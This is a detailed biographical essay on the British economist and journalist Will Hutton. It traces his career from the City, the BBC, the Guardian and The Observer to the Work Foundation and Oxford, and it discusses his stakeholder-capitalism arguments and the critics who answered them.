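# Will Hutton: economics journalist, Observer editor and political economist

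## From the City to economics journalism, 1950–1995

Will Hutton (born 21 May 1950) is a British political economist, journalist and author who writes a column for the Sunday newspaper *The Observer*. He studies how institutions, law and political power shape economic outcomes, mostly in Britain. He made his reputation with *The State We're In* (1995), which attacks the way Britain finances and governs itself. The book sold a hundred thousand copies in a year, according to Dissent's *Labour’s Economics* (1996), although economics books sell poorly in Britain.

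The table lists his main posts. Most of the dates after 2000 come from *Will Hutton*, a biography from Hertford College, the Oxford college he once led. The dates for his stockbroking years were worked out by counting back from his MBA.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| About 1971–77 | Stockbroker in London |
| 1977–78 | MBA student at INSEAD, Fontainebleau |
| About 1978–83 | Producer and reporter, BBC radio and television |
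| 1983–88 | Economics correspondent, BBC2's *Newsnight* |
| 1988–90 | Editor-in-chief, European Business Channel |
| 1990–95 | Economics editor, the *Guardian* |
| 1995–96 | Assistant editor, the *Guardian* |
| 1996–98 | Editor, *The Observer* |
| 1998–2000 | Editor-in-chief, *The Observer* |
| 2000–08 | Chief executive, the Industrial Society (later The Work Foundation) |
| From 2008 | Executive vice-chair, The Work Foundation |
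| 2006–17 | Trustee, the Scott Trust |
| 2011–20 | Principal, Hertford College, Oxford |
| From 2015 | Co-chair, the Purposeful Company |
| From 2021 | President, Academy of Social Sciences |
| From 2022 | Chair of the advisory board, Fairness Foundation |

### Bristol, the City and INSEAD

Hutton recalled in The Independent's *Passed/Failed* (2009) that Garth Pinkney, a teacher at his grammar school in Sidcup, got him interested in economics and gave him *The Economist* to read. He got an upper second in economics and sociology at Bristol University. By his own account, the sociologists wanted to give him a first, but he had done "zero work" for two years and his early economics marks ruled it out.

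He then spent about six years as a stockbroker in the City, London's financial industry. Hertford College describes him as an investment banker in this period, but Granta's *Will Hutton* describes him as a "stockbroker and investment analyst", and the older biographies agree that he was a stockbroker. He told Snoddy in *A better state* (2024) that he was good at the job but did not want to do it for another forty or fifty years, because analysing and trading existing assets had nothing to do with generating wealth.

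When one pension fund sells its shares in a carmaker to another, the carmaker receives nothing. To fund a new factory, it must issue new shares, borrow or keep back profits. The City's defenders reasonably reply that investors buy new shares more readily when they know they can sell them later, so a busy market in existing shares makes new ones cheaper to issue. Hutton did not find this answer sufficient, and in his first book he made investors' wish to be able to sell part of his case against the City.

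He left for INSEAD, the business school at Fontainebleau near Paris, where he took an MBA in 1977–78. His fellow students left him to write up their group projects because he was the only native English speaker, and he later said this was how he became interested in journalism. The decisive push came from Jonathan Story, whom Snoddy describes as a history professor (Snoddy, and Hutton in one preface, spell the name "Storey"). Story made him read Adam Smith, David Ricardo and Alfred Marshall in the original, noticed his passion for "doing capitalism in a different way", and told him to become a journalist.

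### The BBC and a satellite channel

Hutton's City experience got him a producer's job on *Financial World Tonight*, a BBC radio programme. He moved to television with *The Money Programme*, then in 1983 joined *Newsnight*, BBC2's late-evening news and analysis programme, where he stayed until 1988. Gresham College's *Will Hutton* puts his time at the BBC at ten years.

Sources differ on his title at *Newsnight*. Hertford College, Granta and The Independent call him its economics editor, while Gresham College and Snoddy call him its economics correspondent. The earliest evidence favours correspondent. World of Books' *Books by Will Hutton* reproduces an author's note from his *Guardian* years, before *The State We're In* came out, and Furet du Nord's *Biographie de Will Hutton* reproduces another from his time editing *The Observer*. Both notes use "economics correspondent". "Editor" appears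 only in later sources and may come from confusion with his title at the *Guardian*.

In 1988 he became editor-in-chief of the European Business Channel, a satellite venture in Zurich. (Snoddy mistakenly gives 1988, rather than 1996, as the year Hutton took over *The Observer*.) The channel went on air that November with a half-hour breakfast-time business news programme in English and German, repeated later in the day. According to TVARK's *EBC*, cable and satellite services including Sky News carried it. Its owners put the daily audience at between 120,000 and 250,000, too few to attract the advertising it needed. Time Warner considered buying the channel but withdrew, partly because of Swiss limits on foreign ownership, and the channel declared bankruptcy in June 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Swiss TV Business Channel Fails*. Hutton joined the *Guardian* the same year.

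### Keynesians and monetarists

Through the 1980s Hutton reported on a change of economic doctrine. For about three decades after 1945 British governments had followed a version of John Maynard Keynes's economics, which holds that a market economy can stay short of full employment unless government steadies demand and investment. In practice, the Treasury managed demand by spending more or cutting taxes when private spending fell, and doing the reverse when the economy overheated. This method lost credibility in the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together.

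Margaret Thatcher's governments, in office from 1979, turned to monetarism, the doctrine that inflation comes from too much money. It is based on the equation MV = PT, where M is the stock of money, V the number of times a year each pound changes hands, P the average price and T the number of transactions. The equation is true by definition. Monetarists add that V is fairly steady and that T depends on what the economy can produce, so if M grows too fast, P must rise. They conclude that government should set targets for money and restrain its own borrowing. They also oppose government spending to reach full employment, because they believe there is a "natural" rate of unemployment at which inflation holds steady, and that pushing unemployment below that rate only makes prices rise faster.

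Many people, including some Conservatives, objected to monetarism. In *Britain can work*, a London Review of Books review of a book by the Tory dissenter Sir Ian Gilmour, the critic called the equation's symbols "snappy but empty" and asked what was natural about the natural rate. The government also deregulated finance. It lifted controls on moving money abroad in 1979, and in 1986 the "Big Bang" opened the London Stock Exchange to outside ownership and ended its fixed commissions.

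Others besides Hutton blamed the City. In January 1987 Labour's John Smith moved a Commons motion, printed in Hansard's *The City and Industry*, condemning "the short-term perspective of the financial market" for denying industry long-term finance. This complaint is usually called short-termism, meaning that investors and managers favour quick returns over investment that pays off later. Hutton's contribution was to look for an underlying theory.

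### The Revolution That Never Was

Hutton wrote his first book, *The revolution that never was*, while working for the BBC. He signed its preface in November 1985, and Longman published it the next year. (Granta's date of 1987 is wrong, unless it refers to the American edition.) Hutton (1986) set out to show that economists had adopted Keynes's vocabulary but dropped his argument. He thought the "familiar nostrums" of textbook Keynesianism, including big deficits and incomes policies, had little to do with Keynes and had rightly gone out of fashion.

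Hutton begins with a belief he thinks mainstream economics took from Adam Smith's generation of eighteenth-century liberals, that free individuals, left alone, produce a natural order. Modern economists express the same belief in technical terms. Rational people trade until no one can gain from another trade, a point called equilibrium. Since nobody can then do better without somebody else doing worse, equilibrium is also the best available outcome, which economists call a Pareto optimum. Hutton objects that this reasoning is circular: if the economy is out of balance, something must be obstructing the market, so no slump can count against the theory.

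His positive case starts with money. Theorists build their model on barter, where every sale is also a purchase. A farmer who gives up wheat takes cloth at the same moment. With money, the farmer can sell the wheat and not spend the proceeds, so the weaver loses a customer. Production adds to the problem because it takes time. A firm has to hire workers and buy machines before it knows what it will sell, so it acts on expectations, and everyone can be pessimistic at once.

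From this Hutton derives the book's central claim, that market economies adjust mainly through quantities and only partly through prices. When a firm's orders fall, it cuts output and lays people off rather than cutting prices until its goods sell. Those workers then spend less, so other firms lose orders too. Hutton draws here on the American economist Robert Clower's "dual-decision hypothesis". An unemployed worker would buy a car if he had a wage, and the carmaker would hire him if it could sell the car, but he has no money to offer, so his demand never shows up in the market and both can stay stuck indefinitely.

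Classical economists reply by pointing to the "real-balance effect", which Hutton discusses. In a slump prices eventually fall, so people's money buys more, they feel richer and spend, and the economy recovers. Keynesians answer that falling prices also make debts heavier and give people a reason to put off buying. Hutton's own objection in the preface is more practical, that the correction may take too long for people who are out of work now.

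Keynes argued that the interest rate depends on liquidity preference, rather than bringing saving and investment into line as mainstream economics holds. Liquidity preference is the desire to hold money, or assets that can quickly be turned into money, when the future is uncertain. If the City's banks and pension funds want assets they can sell tomorrow, industry will find long-term finance expensive or unobtainable, however much the country saves. Hutton pointed to Britain in 1985, where savings were pouring abroad while firms at home invested too little. He therefore treated the financial system as the main lever of policy, with government spending and taxation playing a smaller part by making up for lost output and steadying expectations.

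The last chapter is about the British constitution, an unusual subject for an economics book. Hutton writes that if markets do not produce the right results by themselves, state intervention is "imperative". That does not follow, because a government can also make things worse. He partly sees the difficulty, and says that Britain's governing process is so weak that the country may need to reform its state institutions before it can run a Keynesian policy at all. This is probably the book's most original point. The main thesis is less new than he makes it sound, because the Swedish economist Axel Leijonhufvud had separated Keynesian economics from the economics of Keynes in 1968. Hutton admits that his version is "less exact" and "more clumsy" than the master's. The people he thanks for comments on the drafts include an opponent, Tim Congdon, one of the City's best-known monetarists.

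### The Guardian and the exchange rate crisis

Hutton ran *The Guardian*'s economics coverage from 1990. The paper belongs to the Scott Trust, which exists to protect its independence and also owned *The Observer* from 1993 until selling it to Tortoise Media. The biggest story of Hutton's years in the role was Black Wednesday, 16 September 1992, when Britain withdrew from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism.

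Britain had joined the European exchange rate mechanism (ERM) in October 1990, in the last days of Thatcher's premiership and against her better judgement (Bogdanor, 2016, *Leaving the European Monetary System in 1992*). Members promised to hold their currencies close to agreed rates, which for sterling was 2.95 German marks. The prime minister and the chancellor had staked their reputations on that rate, according to The Independent (*17 September 1992 From a leading article after Black Wednesday*, 1992). A government has few ways to keep such a promise beyond buying its own currency, raising interest rates or tightening its budget. By 1992 Germany had raised its interest rates to cope with the cost and inflation of reunification, but Britain was in recession and needed low ones.

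According to the Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1992), membership of the Exchange Rate Mechanism had helped for the first eighteen months, when base rates fell from 15 to 10 per cent. Sellers of sterling then overwhelmed the Bank despite heavy official purchases of pounds, and the government suspended membership. Bogdanor judges that the episode destroyed the Conservatives' reputation for sound economic management.

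The crash embarrassed nearly everyone else too. The Spectator's *Black Wednesday remembered* (2002) collects praise for the ERM from Neil Kinnock, Gordon Brown and the *Financial Times*. Green Left's *The crash of the pound* quotes the *Guardian*'s own leader from the next morning, which put Labour and the Liberal Democrats in the same "circle of chums" as the Cabinet. In 1986 Hutton had complained of ministers who let exchange rates find their market level. The ERM was the opposite policy and it failed as well, so the crash did not simply bear out what he had written.

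His coverage of the crisis won him Political Journalist of the Year in the awards of *What the Papers Say*, Granada Television's programme about the press. Biographers date the prize to either 1992 or 1993, but he almost certainly received it early in 1993, for his journalism of 1992. The two early author's notes tie it to the 1992 crisis, and the programme gave its awards early in the year for the previous year's work. A profile of the tabloid editor Richard Stott in The Independent, for example, describes the judges considering the papers of 1993 in February 1994. Leapman (1994), in *Reporter nurtures a scoop*, does not list Hutton among that year's winners.

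In a 1997 profile for *Times Higher Education*, Hutton told Baty that he had based much of his *Guardian* commentary on academic journals and on books that scholars sent him. He saw his job as linking academic debate to government policy. An example from outside the *Guardian* is his April 1992 review of a book in which Lord Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times*, predicted that excessive debt would cause a savage deflation. The London Review of Books' *Will Hutton* reproduces the opening lines, in which he finds "more than a modicum of good reason" for the book's pessimism and attributes the rest to conservative prejudice. Hutton took private debt seriously, and had asked in 1986 why economists thought public borrowing inflationary and private borrowing harmless.

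By then Hutton had developed much of the material for his later bestseller. His 1986 book had chapters on the financial system and the British state, and by the early 1990s he sat on the council of Charter 88, a campaign for a written constitution. The 1986 book had no chapter on how companies are run, but for that he could draw on his time at INSEAD, where the economist Edith Penrose had taught him. Peter Swann of Manchester Business School told Baty that Penrose had shown the firm to be a more complex social body than one run only for its shareholders, and Hutton credited her with starting "the early stakeholding stuff".

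## The State We're In and the editorship of The Observer, 1995–2000

Hutton combined his ideas about finance, the firm and the state into a single argument in *The State We're In*, which Jonathan Cape published in January 1995, while he was still at the *Guardian*. John Major's Conservative government was deeply unpopular, and Tony Blair had led Labour for six months. R. W. Johnson, reviewing the book in the *London Review of Books*, read it as a platform for Labour and pointed out that Blair's adviser David Miliband had helped with it.

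### Finance, work and the constitution

The argument starts in the City, where large investing institutions, such as pension funds, owned most of the shares in Britain's quoted companies and could sell them at any time. A company that cuts its dividend to pay for a new factory risks a fall in its share price, which makes a takeover bid more likely and puts the managers' jobs at risk. Boards therefore approve only investments that promise high returns quickly. According to The Independent's *The Book Review* (1995), Hutton showed how Germany and Japan had built institutions that protect firms from this pressure. Even a critic of the book, writing in Prospect's *A stake of one's own* (1997), thought Hutton and the economist John Kay were right about the damage takeovers do.

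An example with invented figures shows how much the required return matters. A firm can spend £100m on a plant that will earn £18m a year for ten years. Money later is worth less than money now, so the firm discounts each year's £18m at the return its investors require. At 10 per cent, the first payment is worth £18m ÷ 1.1, or £16.4m, and the tenth is worth £18m ÷ 1.1¹⁰, or £6.9m. The ten payments together are worth about £111m, so the firm builds the plant. At 20 per cent they are worth about £75m, so the firm rejects it. The higher rate reduces the value of the first payment by only about 8 per cent but that of the tenth by more than half, to £2.9m. High required returns therefore count most against projects that pay off late, so Hutton's complaints about high returns and short-termism are largely the same.

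Firms that don't invest have to compete in other ways. In a passage that Baty quotes, Hutton complained that British business too often saw the key to success as "the capacity to exploit labour". He thought this had split the workforce into three groups, and Hodges (1996), in *Feel-bad folly*, gives his definitions:

| Share of workforce | Who they are |
|---|---|
| Top 40% | People in tenured full-time jobs or secure self-employment |
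| Middle 30% | The insecurely self-employed, casual workers, and part-timers who want full-time work |
| Bottom 30% | People out of work or earning poverty wages |

Hutton called this the 30/30/40 society. He noted that the top group was about the size of what the American economist J. K. Galbraith had called the "constituency of contentment", the voters comfortable enough to want little changed. In Britain 40 per cent of the vote is nearly enough to win an election. The Conservatives won four in a row from 1979 to 1992 with between 42 and 44 per cent. Without a written constitution, little could stop a government with a Commons majority, and ministers also filled public bodies with their own supporters. Hutton called this system a "semi-feudal state". *Betrayal and Discontent* (Callinicos, 1996) quotes his view that it was "a fundamental cause of Britain's economic and social problems".

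### The remedies

Hutton's alternative was stakeholder capitalism, a market economy in which firms answer to workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The term came from management theory. Times Higher Education's *Stakeholding* (1997) lists the main proposals as compulsory worker directors, fuller employment rights, higher taxes on the rich, a national investment bank to provide long-term finance and a "republican" constitution that would give more power to the regions. According to the same piece, Hutton summed it all up as "being nice to people". He also wanted a written constitution, a modernised Parliament and an independent but accountable central bank.

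Hutton was willing to start company reform with a voluntary code but thought it would eventually need legislation. He explained why in April 1996 in *Interview with Will Hutton*, in the *Labour and Trade Union Review*, a small left-wing magazine. If most firms agree to take the long view, any firm that breaks the agreement gains an advantage. For example, a firm that trains no apprentices saves the cost and can then hire those its rivals have trained. Each firm might prefer that all of them train, but none can afford to go first, so Hutton called a purely voluntary approach "still-born". He also insisted that a government that imposed obligations on the unemployed had to impose them just as strictly on company directors.

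Some of the programme was not obviously left-wing. Hutton did not ask for renationalisation, and he suggested bringing back grammar schools to draw the middle classes into state education. To *The Independent*'s reviewer, the first part of the book, angry at everything since 1979, seemed to lead back to the post-war consensus, but the last three chapters set out an "anti-statist manifesto" that would hand power to cities, regulators and housing associations. The reviewer thought those chapters alone worth the cover price.

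### Sales and reception

Hutton's editor, Neil Belton, had to struggle to persuade his sales executives that *The State We're In* would sell more than 2,000 copies, according to Jack's *What's a book about economics got that Jeffrey Archer hasn't?* (1996). Cape reprinted it four times within weeks, according to Rees's *Blair's road to revolution* (1995). It had sold about 50,000 hardbacks by January 1996, when the new paperback topped the bestseller lists. That April, Hutton put total sales at close to 150,000. *Dissent*'s figure of 100,000 copies in a year therefore probably includes early paperback sales.

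Jack attributed the book's success to its title, its literary-looking jacket and a front-cover endorsement from the novelist Ian McEwan, but above all to its mixture of anger and hope. Conway (2024) recalls in *How to mend a broken economy* that other progressive manifestos were circulating at the time, including a report from Labour's Commission on Social Justice, but that none caught the public mood as Hutton's did.

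Reviewers who shared Hutton's politics still had complaints. Johnson thought the attack on the Thatcher years was very well done, but the book left him less sure of remedies he had already agreed with. Hutton's tone put him off, particularly in the opening, which treats the breakdown of royal marriages as a symptom of national crisis. *The Independent*'s reviewer called parts of the history "nostalgia masquerading as history", because Hutton said almost nothing about why so many voters had been fed up with the 1970s or what consumers had gained since.

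The Conservative MP John Redwood debated Hutton in January 1996 and called the book "a prospectus for ruin". Business was more divided. The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), the main employers' body, opened an inquiry into corporate governance and short-termism, which Hutton credited partly to his book. He also said that when the CBI's head, Adair Turner, briefly mentioned stakeholding in a speech, members rang to threaten to stop their contributions.

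### Blair and the stakeholder economy

On 8 January 1996 Blair told a business audience in Singapore that he wanted a "Stakeholder Economy". Hutton was one of several sources of the phrase. Stuart Thomson writes in a pamphlet on stakeholding that close advisers brought the idea to Blair, and that Kay and the management writer Charles Handy had also discussed it. The Labour MP Frank Field had been promoting "stakeholder welfare", which also influenced Blair's language, according to Prospect's *Welfare's fallow Field* (1996).

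Blair meant something different by it. His speech, printed in *A stake in the future*, describes an economy "in which opportunity is available to all, advancement is through merit". Most of the speech is about unemployment, welfare, schools and new technology. It turns to companies near the end, where Blair says he would like them to become more like communities or partnerships but that legislation cannot guarantee this. Hutton wanted to change what companies owed to people, by law if necessary, whereas Blair mainly wanted to improve people's chances in the economy as it stood.

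Noel Thompson's *Supply Side Socialism* recounts that the Labour leadership quickly distanced itself from John Monks, the head of the Trades Union Congress, when he suggested that unions could represent workers' stake in their companies. Labour's practical suggestions were modest. *The Independent* reported that the party's City spokesman, Alistair Darling, was promoting employee share ownership and that compulsion was unlikely. Hutton was patient in public, telling his interviewer in April that Labour had working parties on almost every part of company law and that he understood its caution after four election defeats.

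By February 1997 Blair had dropped the theme. *Prospect*'s writer, who supported stakeholding, said it "came and went in an instant". Blackburn, in *Symptoms of Euro Denial*, says one reason was that business leaders took "stakeholding" as code for government intervention, and adds that Hutton never got the adviser's job he had hoped for. Kay (2014) wrote in *Beyond shareholder value* that "nothing came of it", with the partial exception of the Companies Act of 2006, which he thought leaned towards a stakeholder view. That view is generous, because the Act tells directors to consider employees, suppliers and the community as part of promoting the company's success for the benefit of its members, who are its shareholders.

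Labour carried out more of the constitutional programme. Within three years of taking office it had created a Scottish parliament and a Welsh assembly, removed most hereditary peers from the House of Lords and given the Bank of England control of interest rates. Hutton had argued for such reforms, though he can't take much credit for devolution, because Labour had already committed itself to it under Blair's predecessor, John Smith. Labour did not introduce a written constitution or change the voting system for Westminster elections.

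### The critics and two more books

Hutton answered his critics in *The State to Come*, a short book he wrote in five weeks and finished on 9 March 1997, in time for the general election in May. In the preface, he complained that much of the criticism came from people who had read the reviews rather than the book. He was also annoyed with allies who talked vaguely about changing the culture. His main target is what he calls the Conservative belief that "Contract is King", meaning that society works best when everyone, from hospitals to suppliers, deals through contracts they can always renegotiate. He objects that one side often has more power or knowledge than the other, which makes these contracts unstable and inefficient.

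This was also his best answer to economic liberals such as Samuel Brittan of the *Financial Times*, who argued that stakeholding blurs accountability. Shareholders can judge a manager by profits, but one who must satisfy five groups can defend almost any decision by pointing to a group that it helped. Hutton replied that trust, fairness and a sense of obligation make markets work better, so a firm that honours them need not be less efficient. That may well be true on average, but it gives a board little guidance when closing a plant would benefit investors and ruin a town.

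Kay later cited the chemical company ICI as evidence for Hutton's argument. In 1987 ICI said it aimed to serve customers through chemistry and so enrich shareholders, employees and communities. In 1994 it announced that its objective was to maximise value for shareholders, and its share price fell from almost £10 in 1997 to under £1 in 2003. But ICI had spun off its very profitable drugs business as Zeneca in 1993, which left it a weaker company regardless of its stated objective.

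The Conservative MP David Willetts called stakeholding an alien import and pointed out that Germany and Japan, the countries that practised it, were in serious trouble. Japan was struggling after a property and share bubble collapsed, and Germany had slipped back into recession. Hutton answered the charge of copying by saying that his programme "emphatically does not mean constructing the current German economy in Britain" and that reform had to suit Britain's own institutions.

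*Prospect*'s writer raised an objection that is harder to answer, about the cheap capital Hutton envied. German and Japanese firms could borrow cheaply because savers there accepted poor returns, and in Japan the cheap money had paid for a surge of uneconomic projects. The arithmetic used earlier also shows how this can happen. A £100m plant that earns £14m a year for ten years is worth about £108m at a required return of 5 per cent and about £86m at 10 per cent. If savers could get 10 per cent elsewhere, a firm that requires only 5 per cent will build a plant that wastes their money. Hutton therefore had to show that British investors demanded excessive returns, not just high ones. The same writer added that Britain had grown about as fast as Germany, France and Italy over the previous decade and a half, which is awkward for a theory of national decline.

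Critics also attacked the 30/30/40 figures. Peter Robinson of the London School of Economics, himself on the centre-left, used the book to reconstruct the three groups and confirmed the split. He then did the same for 1984 and found that "very little has changed". Hodges also reports Robinson's figures showing that part-timers rose from 4 per cent of workers in 1951 to 16 per cent in 1971 and 22 per cent in 1991, with the fastest growth in the 1960s, long before Thatcher. Only self-employment changed sharply after 1979, rising from about 7.5 to 13 per cent of workers by 1990, and that group included prosperous barristers. Simon Burgess of Bristol University found that women's jobs lasted as long in the early 1990s as in 1975, and that men's had shortened by only about a year.

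But averages can hide changes. The Independent described research by Paul Gregg and Jonathan Wadsworth showing that jobs had become shorter for people of any given age, and concluded that insecurity was real but concentrated in particular groups. Burgess also suggested that worried people might work longer hours to protect their jobs, which would keep job lengths stable. Hutton had made long hours part of his case, telling his 1996 interviewer that at least a quarter of men worked more than 50 hours a week. 30/30/40 was a fair description of Britain in the mid-1990s but poor evidence that Thatcherism had created the divide. Robinson agreed that unemployment and wage inequality had got much worse, and Hutton's case would have been stronger had he relied on those.

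Callinicos objected from the left that Labour could not build stakeholder capitalism while accepting that global markets had ended national economic management. Hutton rejected that premise, arguing that finance had gone global but production had mostly gone regional, with American firms moving plants to Mexico and European firms moving them to Poland. He concluded that European governments could still set terms if they acted together, which helps explain why *The State to Come* supports joining the single currency.

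That book had a rougher reception than its predecessor. Robert Taylor of the *Financial Times*, reviewing it for *The Spectator*, called it an "excitable little tract" and imagined New Labour's spin doctors laughing at it. *The Stakeholding Society* (Hutton, 1998) then collected ten years of his journalism, essays and pamphlets, covering subjects from monetarism to New Labour's first year in office. Its publisher dates it to December 1998, so Granta's date of 1999 is slightly late.

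### Editing The Observer

Hutton became editor of *The Observer* in spring 1996. The Scott Trust had bought the paper for £27m, and it was losing money and readers. He was the trust's third editor in about three years. His predecessor, Andrew Jaspan, had lasted 13 months. In *Observe the difference*, Brown describes Jaspan's removal as a "ruthless coup" that people believed the *Guardian*'s editor, Alan Rusbridger, had organised. Brown also points out that the removal fitted oddly with Hutton's writing on employee rights.

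Hutton did not reverse the fall in sales. The table combines figures from Brown, *The Independent* and Glover (1997), in *The Observer's editor is larger than life but, alas, his paper isn't*.

| Date | Average sale | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Just over 500,000 | The Independent |
| Early 1995 | About 470,000 | The Independent |
| November 1995 | 483,499 | Glover |
| Spring 1997 | 450,090 | Brown |
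| May 1997 | 480,426 | Glover |
| June 1997 | About 450,000 | Glover |

The general election caused the rise in May 1997. Hutton told Snoddy that sales passed 700,000 on the weekends before and after polling day, then fell straight back. The May average makes that hard to believe, at least for the second weekend. If the other three issues that month sold about 450,000 each, the post-election issue sold roughly 570,000.

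The work he remembered most fondly from the job was a set of expensive opinion polls in 50 marginal constituencies before the election. Under Britain's voting system, the candidate with the most votes wins the seat, so Labour and Liberal Democrat supporters could let a Conservative in by splitting their votes. Unlike national polls, constituency polls could show them which of the two parties had the better chance locally.

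Rusbridger said that Hutton had given The Observer back "its soul and intellectual credibility". Glover disliked the new masthead and the thin foreign coverage but thought the paper had improved a little and stood for something again, slightly to the left of Blair. Blackburn, from further left, thought the editorials were weakened by Hutton's hope that Blair and his chancellor, Gordon Brown, would come round to his views. Meanwhile, the paper was losing between £5m and £10m a year. Glover observed that the trust had sacked two editors with better sales than Hutton's and could not easily admit that a third was failing.

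The trust replaced Hutton in 1998. He told Snoddy that he left the editorship "by agreement". At the time, The Independent's *Is Alton up to the climb ahead?* reported that the newsroom had split between his supporters and those of his deputy, Jocelyn Targett, who wanted to turn the paper into a magazine with a newspaper inside. One plan was to sell it in a bag, and staff called it the "mag in a bag". News and features had become so mixed that the paper looked confused. The trust gave the job to Roger Alton, the *Guardian*'s features editor, and The Media Leader's *Observer Sees A New Editor* reported that Hutton would become editor-in-chief and stay on as a columnist.

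That September Alton made 17 journalists redundant. Robins (1998), in *'Observer' axes 17 journalists in cull*, reported that the paper's union members passed a motion blaming Hutton and complaining that he had kept a "grossly inflated salary in a new elevated post". They had reason to be angry, but sales had been falling since before Hutton arrived. Alton later got sales rising consistently, according to Ponsford (2007), in *Alton praised for turning round 'shaky' Observer*, which suggests that the decline was not inevitable.

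These reports also show that Hutton edited the paper for about two years, from 1996 to 1998, and was then editor-in-chief until he left in 2000 to run the Industrial Society. Snoddy's reference to a four-year editorship and the 1999 end date in Press Gazette's *Hutton joins Scott Trust* (2004) are therefore incorrect.

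## The Work Foundation, government reviews and Oxford, 2000–2020

Hutton left *The Observer* in 2000 and became chief executive of the Industrial Society, a charity best known for workplace training. Robert Hyde, a London vicar, had founded it in 1918 as the Boys' Welfare Association, to improve conditions for boys in munitions factories. By 2001 it ran over 150 courses and trained more than 50,000 people a year, according to a company statement carried by Tech Monitor. Hutton wanted it to study work and argue for better workplaces instead.

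### From training to research

In late 2001 the society sold its training arm to the outsourcing company Capita for £23m in cash. It kept its policy teams, consultancy, and leadership and coaching businesses, as Personnel Today's *Capita deal gives Industrial Society learning arm 'a dynamic future'* reported. In April 2002 it relaunched as The Work Foundation. Starr (2002), in *Office Politics*, describes a lavish launch at which the chancellor, Gordon Brown, regretted that his predecessors had taken so little part in public discussion of work. *Thinktank purchase splits opinion* (2010), in Lancaster University's student newspaper SCAN, wrongly dates the new name to 2000.

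Hutton explained the change to the training trade in *Industrial Society becomes Work Foundation*. Britain had plenty of jobs, he wrote, but most of its workplaces weren't especially productive or happy. The foundation's research showed that satisfaction with pay, prospects, hours and workload had roughly halved. He thought low productivity and disaffected workers were "different sides of the same coin", and proposed to remedy both by applying stakeholder capitalism to the workplace. As evidence, he said that companies that last and stay profitable all find ways to win their workers' commitment. But profitable firms can also afford to treat people well, and looking only at survivors leaves out any that treated people well and failed.

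The foundation soon took up government policy too. Amble (2002), in *Millions of UK pensioners face grim retirement*, reported the foundation's call for a higher basic state pension and an end to "contracting out", under which workers gave up part of their state pension for a private one. Governments later made similar changes, and the new state pension of 2016 ended contracting out altogether.

The sale to Capita brought Hutton his first serious criticism as a manager. In the *Spectator* article *Will Hutton, Feral Capitalist*, Matthews (2002), a lecturer at Cardiff Business School, accused him of the same deal-making that *The State We're In* condemns. Staff complained that management had presented them with a "done deal", and those who refused to transfer to Capita lost their redundancy rights. Another 45 jobs, about a quarter of those left, were due to go. Matthews also reported an estimate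 that the foundation had been losing £500,000 a month, which nobody there would confirm or deny. The foundation replied through its solicitors that it had put the sale to staff and their union "at a very early stage", and that it had expected to trade at a loss for a limited period while it built up its consultancy work.

Much depended on that consultancy work. The training arm had made about £3m, before audit, in the year to June 2001, and the foundation would have needed a 13 per cent return on the £23m price to earn as much each year. At 5 per cent, it would have earned £1.15m, and any capital spent on covering losses would have reduced that income.

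### The insolvency of 2010

In 2008 Hutton handed the daily running of the foundation to Stephen Bevan, its new managing director, and became executive vice-chair. The accounts for that year show an operating loss of £1.77m, according to *Issue 66* (2010) of subtext, a newsletter written by Lancaster University staff. They also list 70 employees, compared with roughly 180 implied by the 2002 figures. By October 2010 the foundation had 43 employees, and its accounts for 2009 were 185 days overdue.

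On 21 October 2010 the High Court received a petition to wind up the foundation because its pension deficit had made it insolvent. The next day Accountancy Age's *Insolvent Work Foundation sold by FRP Advisory* (2010) reported that the provisional liquidators had sold it to Lancaster University in a "pre-packaged" deal, one arranged before the insolvency began. *Lancaster Uni acquires The Work Foundation* put the deficit at £26.9m, about four and a half times the foundation's annual revenue.

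The deficit came from a defined-benefit scheme, which promises pensions based on salary and length of service and leaves the employer to make up any shortfall. FRP Advisory (2011), the liquidators' firm, said the scheme dated from 1951 and had about 600 members, only three of them still building up a pension. Lancaster told SCAN (*University buys thinktank*, 2010) that it had not taken on the deficit, but refused to disclose the price. HRZone reported that all 43 staff, including Hutton, kept their jobs. The creditors, chiefly the pension fund, did not get all they were owed.

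On 31 October *The Sunday Times* criticised Hutton for using the foundation to campaign while neglecting it as a business, under the headline "Will Hutton 'sold out' work charity". The foundation's 2002 reply that its losses were planned and temporary was no longer convincing. The liquidators blamed the pension deficit, which is a better defence, since most of the members had probably earned their pensions at the old Industrial Society and deficits grew across Britain after the financial crisis. But the operating loss was a separate problem, and the foundation had sold a profitable business that might have helped to reduce the deficit. Hutton, who was vice-chair when the foundation failed, had been chief executive at the time of that sale.

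The foundation kept losing money after its sale to Lancaster. In December 2011, subtext's *Issue 83* (2011) reported that the foundation was understood to be still draining the university's finances.

### Europe and China

Hutton wrote two books on the world economy while he was chief executive. *The World We're In* (2002), published in America as *A Declaration of Interdependence*, compares American and European capitalism. Hutton argues that American conservatives treat property as a nearly absolute right and the state as a threat to it. Europeans, in his account, expect owners to accept obligations in return, and they pay for a stronger welfare state and public life. He thought Britain belonged with Europe and should join the euro.

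He also denied that Europe's fairness made it inefficient. France and Germany did produce about as much per hour as the United States, and their income per head was lower in large part because people worked shorter hours. But American productivity had been growing faster since the mid-1990s, which a comparison of levels doesn't show. Two years later Hutton helped to write a report that took Europe's lag much more seriously.

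The report came from a group under Wim Kok, a former Dutch prime minister, with Hutton as rapporteur, the person responsible for drafting. EU leaders had asked it to review the Lisbon strategy, their plan of 2000 to make Europe the world's most competitive knowledge economy by 2010. In November 2004 the group reported that the growth gap with North America and Asia had widened. It blamed an overloaded agenda, poor coordination and governments that lacked the will to act. It wanted the EU to concentrate on growth and jobs, with national action plans and public league tables to embarrass the laggards. The European Commission relaunched the strategy along these lines in 2005 but dropped the league tables, so governments could miss their targets without much embarrassment. In 2010 the EU spent about 2 per cent of its output on research, against a target of 3. (A University of Glasgow biography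 dates the Kok inquiry to 2005, the year of the relaunch.)

*The Writing on the Wall* (2007) argues that China could not go on growing as it had without political change. Chinese households consumed little, and state banks lent their savings to favoured firms, often for unprofitable projects. Growth therefore relied on ever more investment and on exports. Hutton thought China needed independent courts, a free press and secure property, which allow people to expose bad investments and profit from good ideas. The Communist Party could not permit these without loosening its control. He expected this contradiction to end in reform or crisis, and he urged the West to keep its markets open in the meantime.

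His critics had good reason to ask whether Western institutions were the only route to wealth, since South Korea and Taiwan industrialised under authoritarian governments and became democracies later. Hutton could answer that they did become democracies, and that China was still at the stage where authoritarian rule works.

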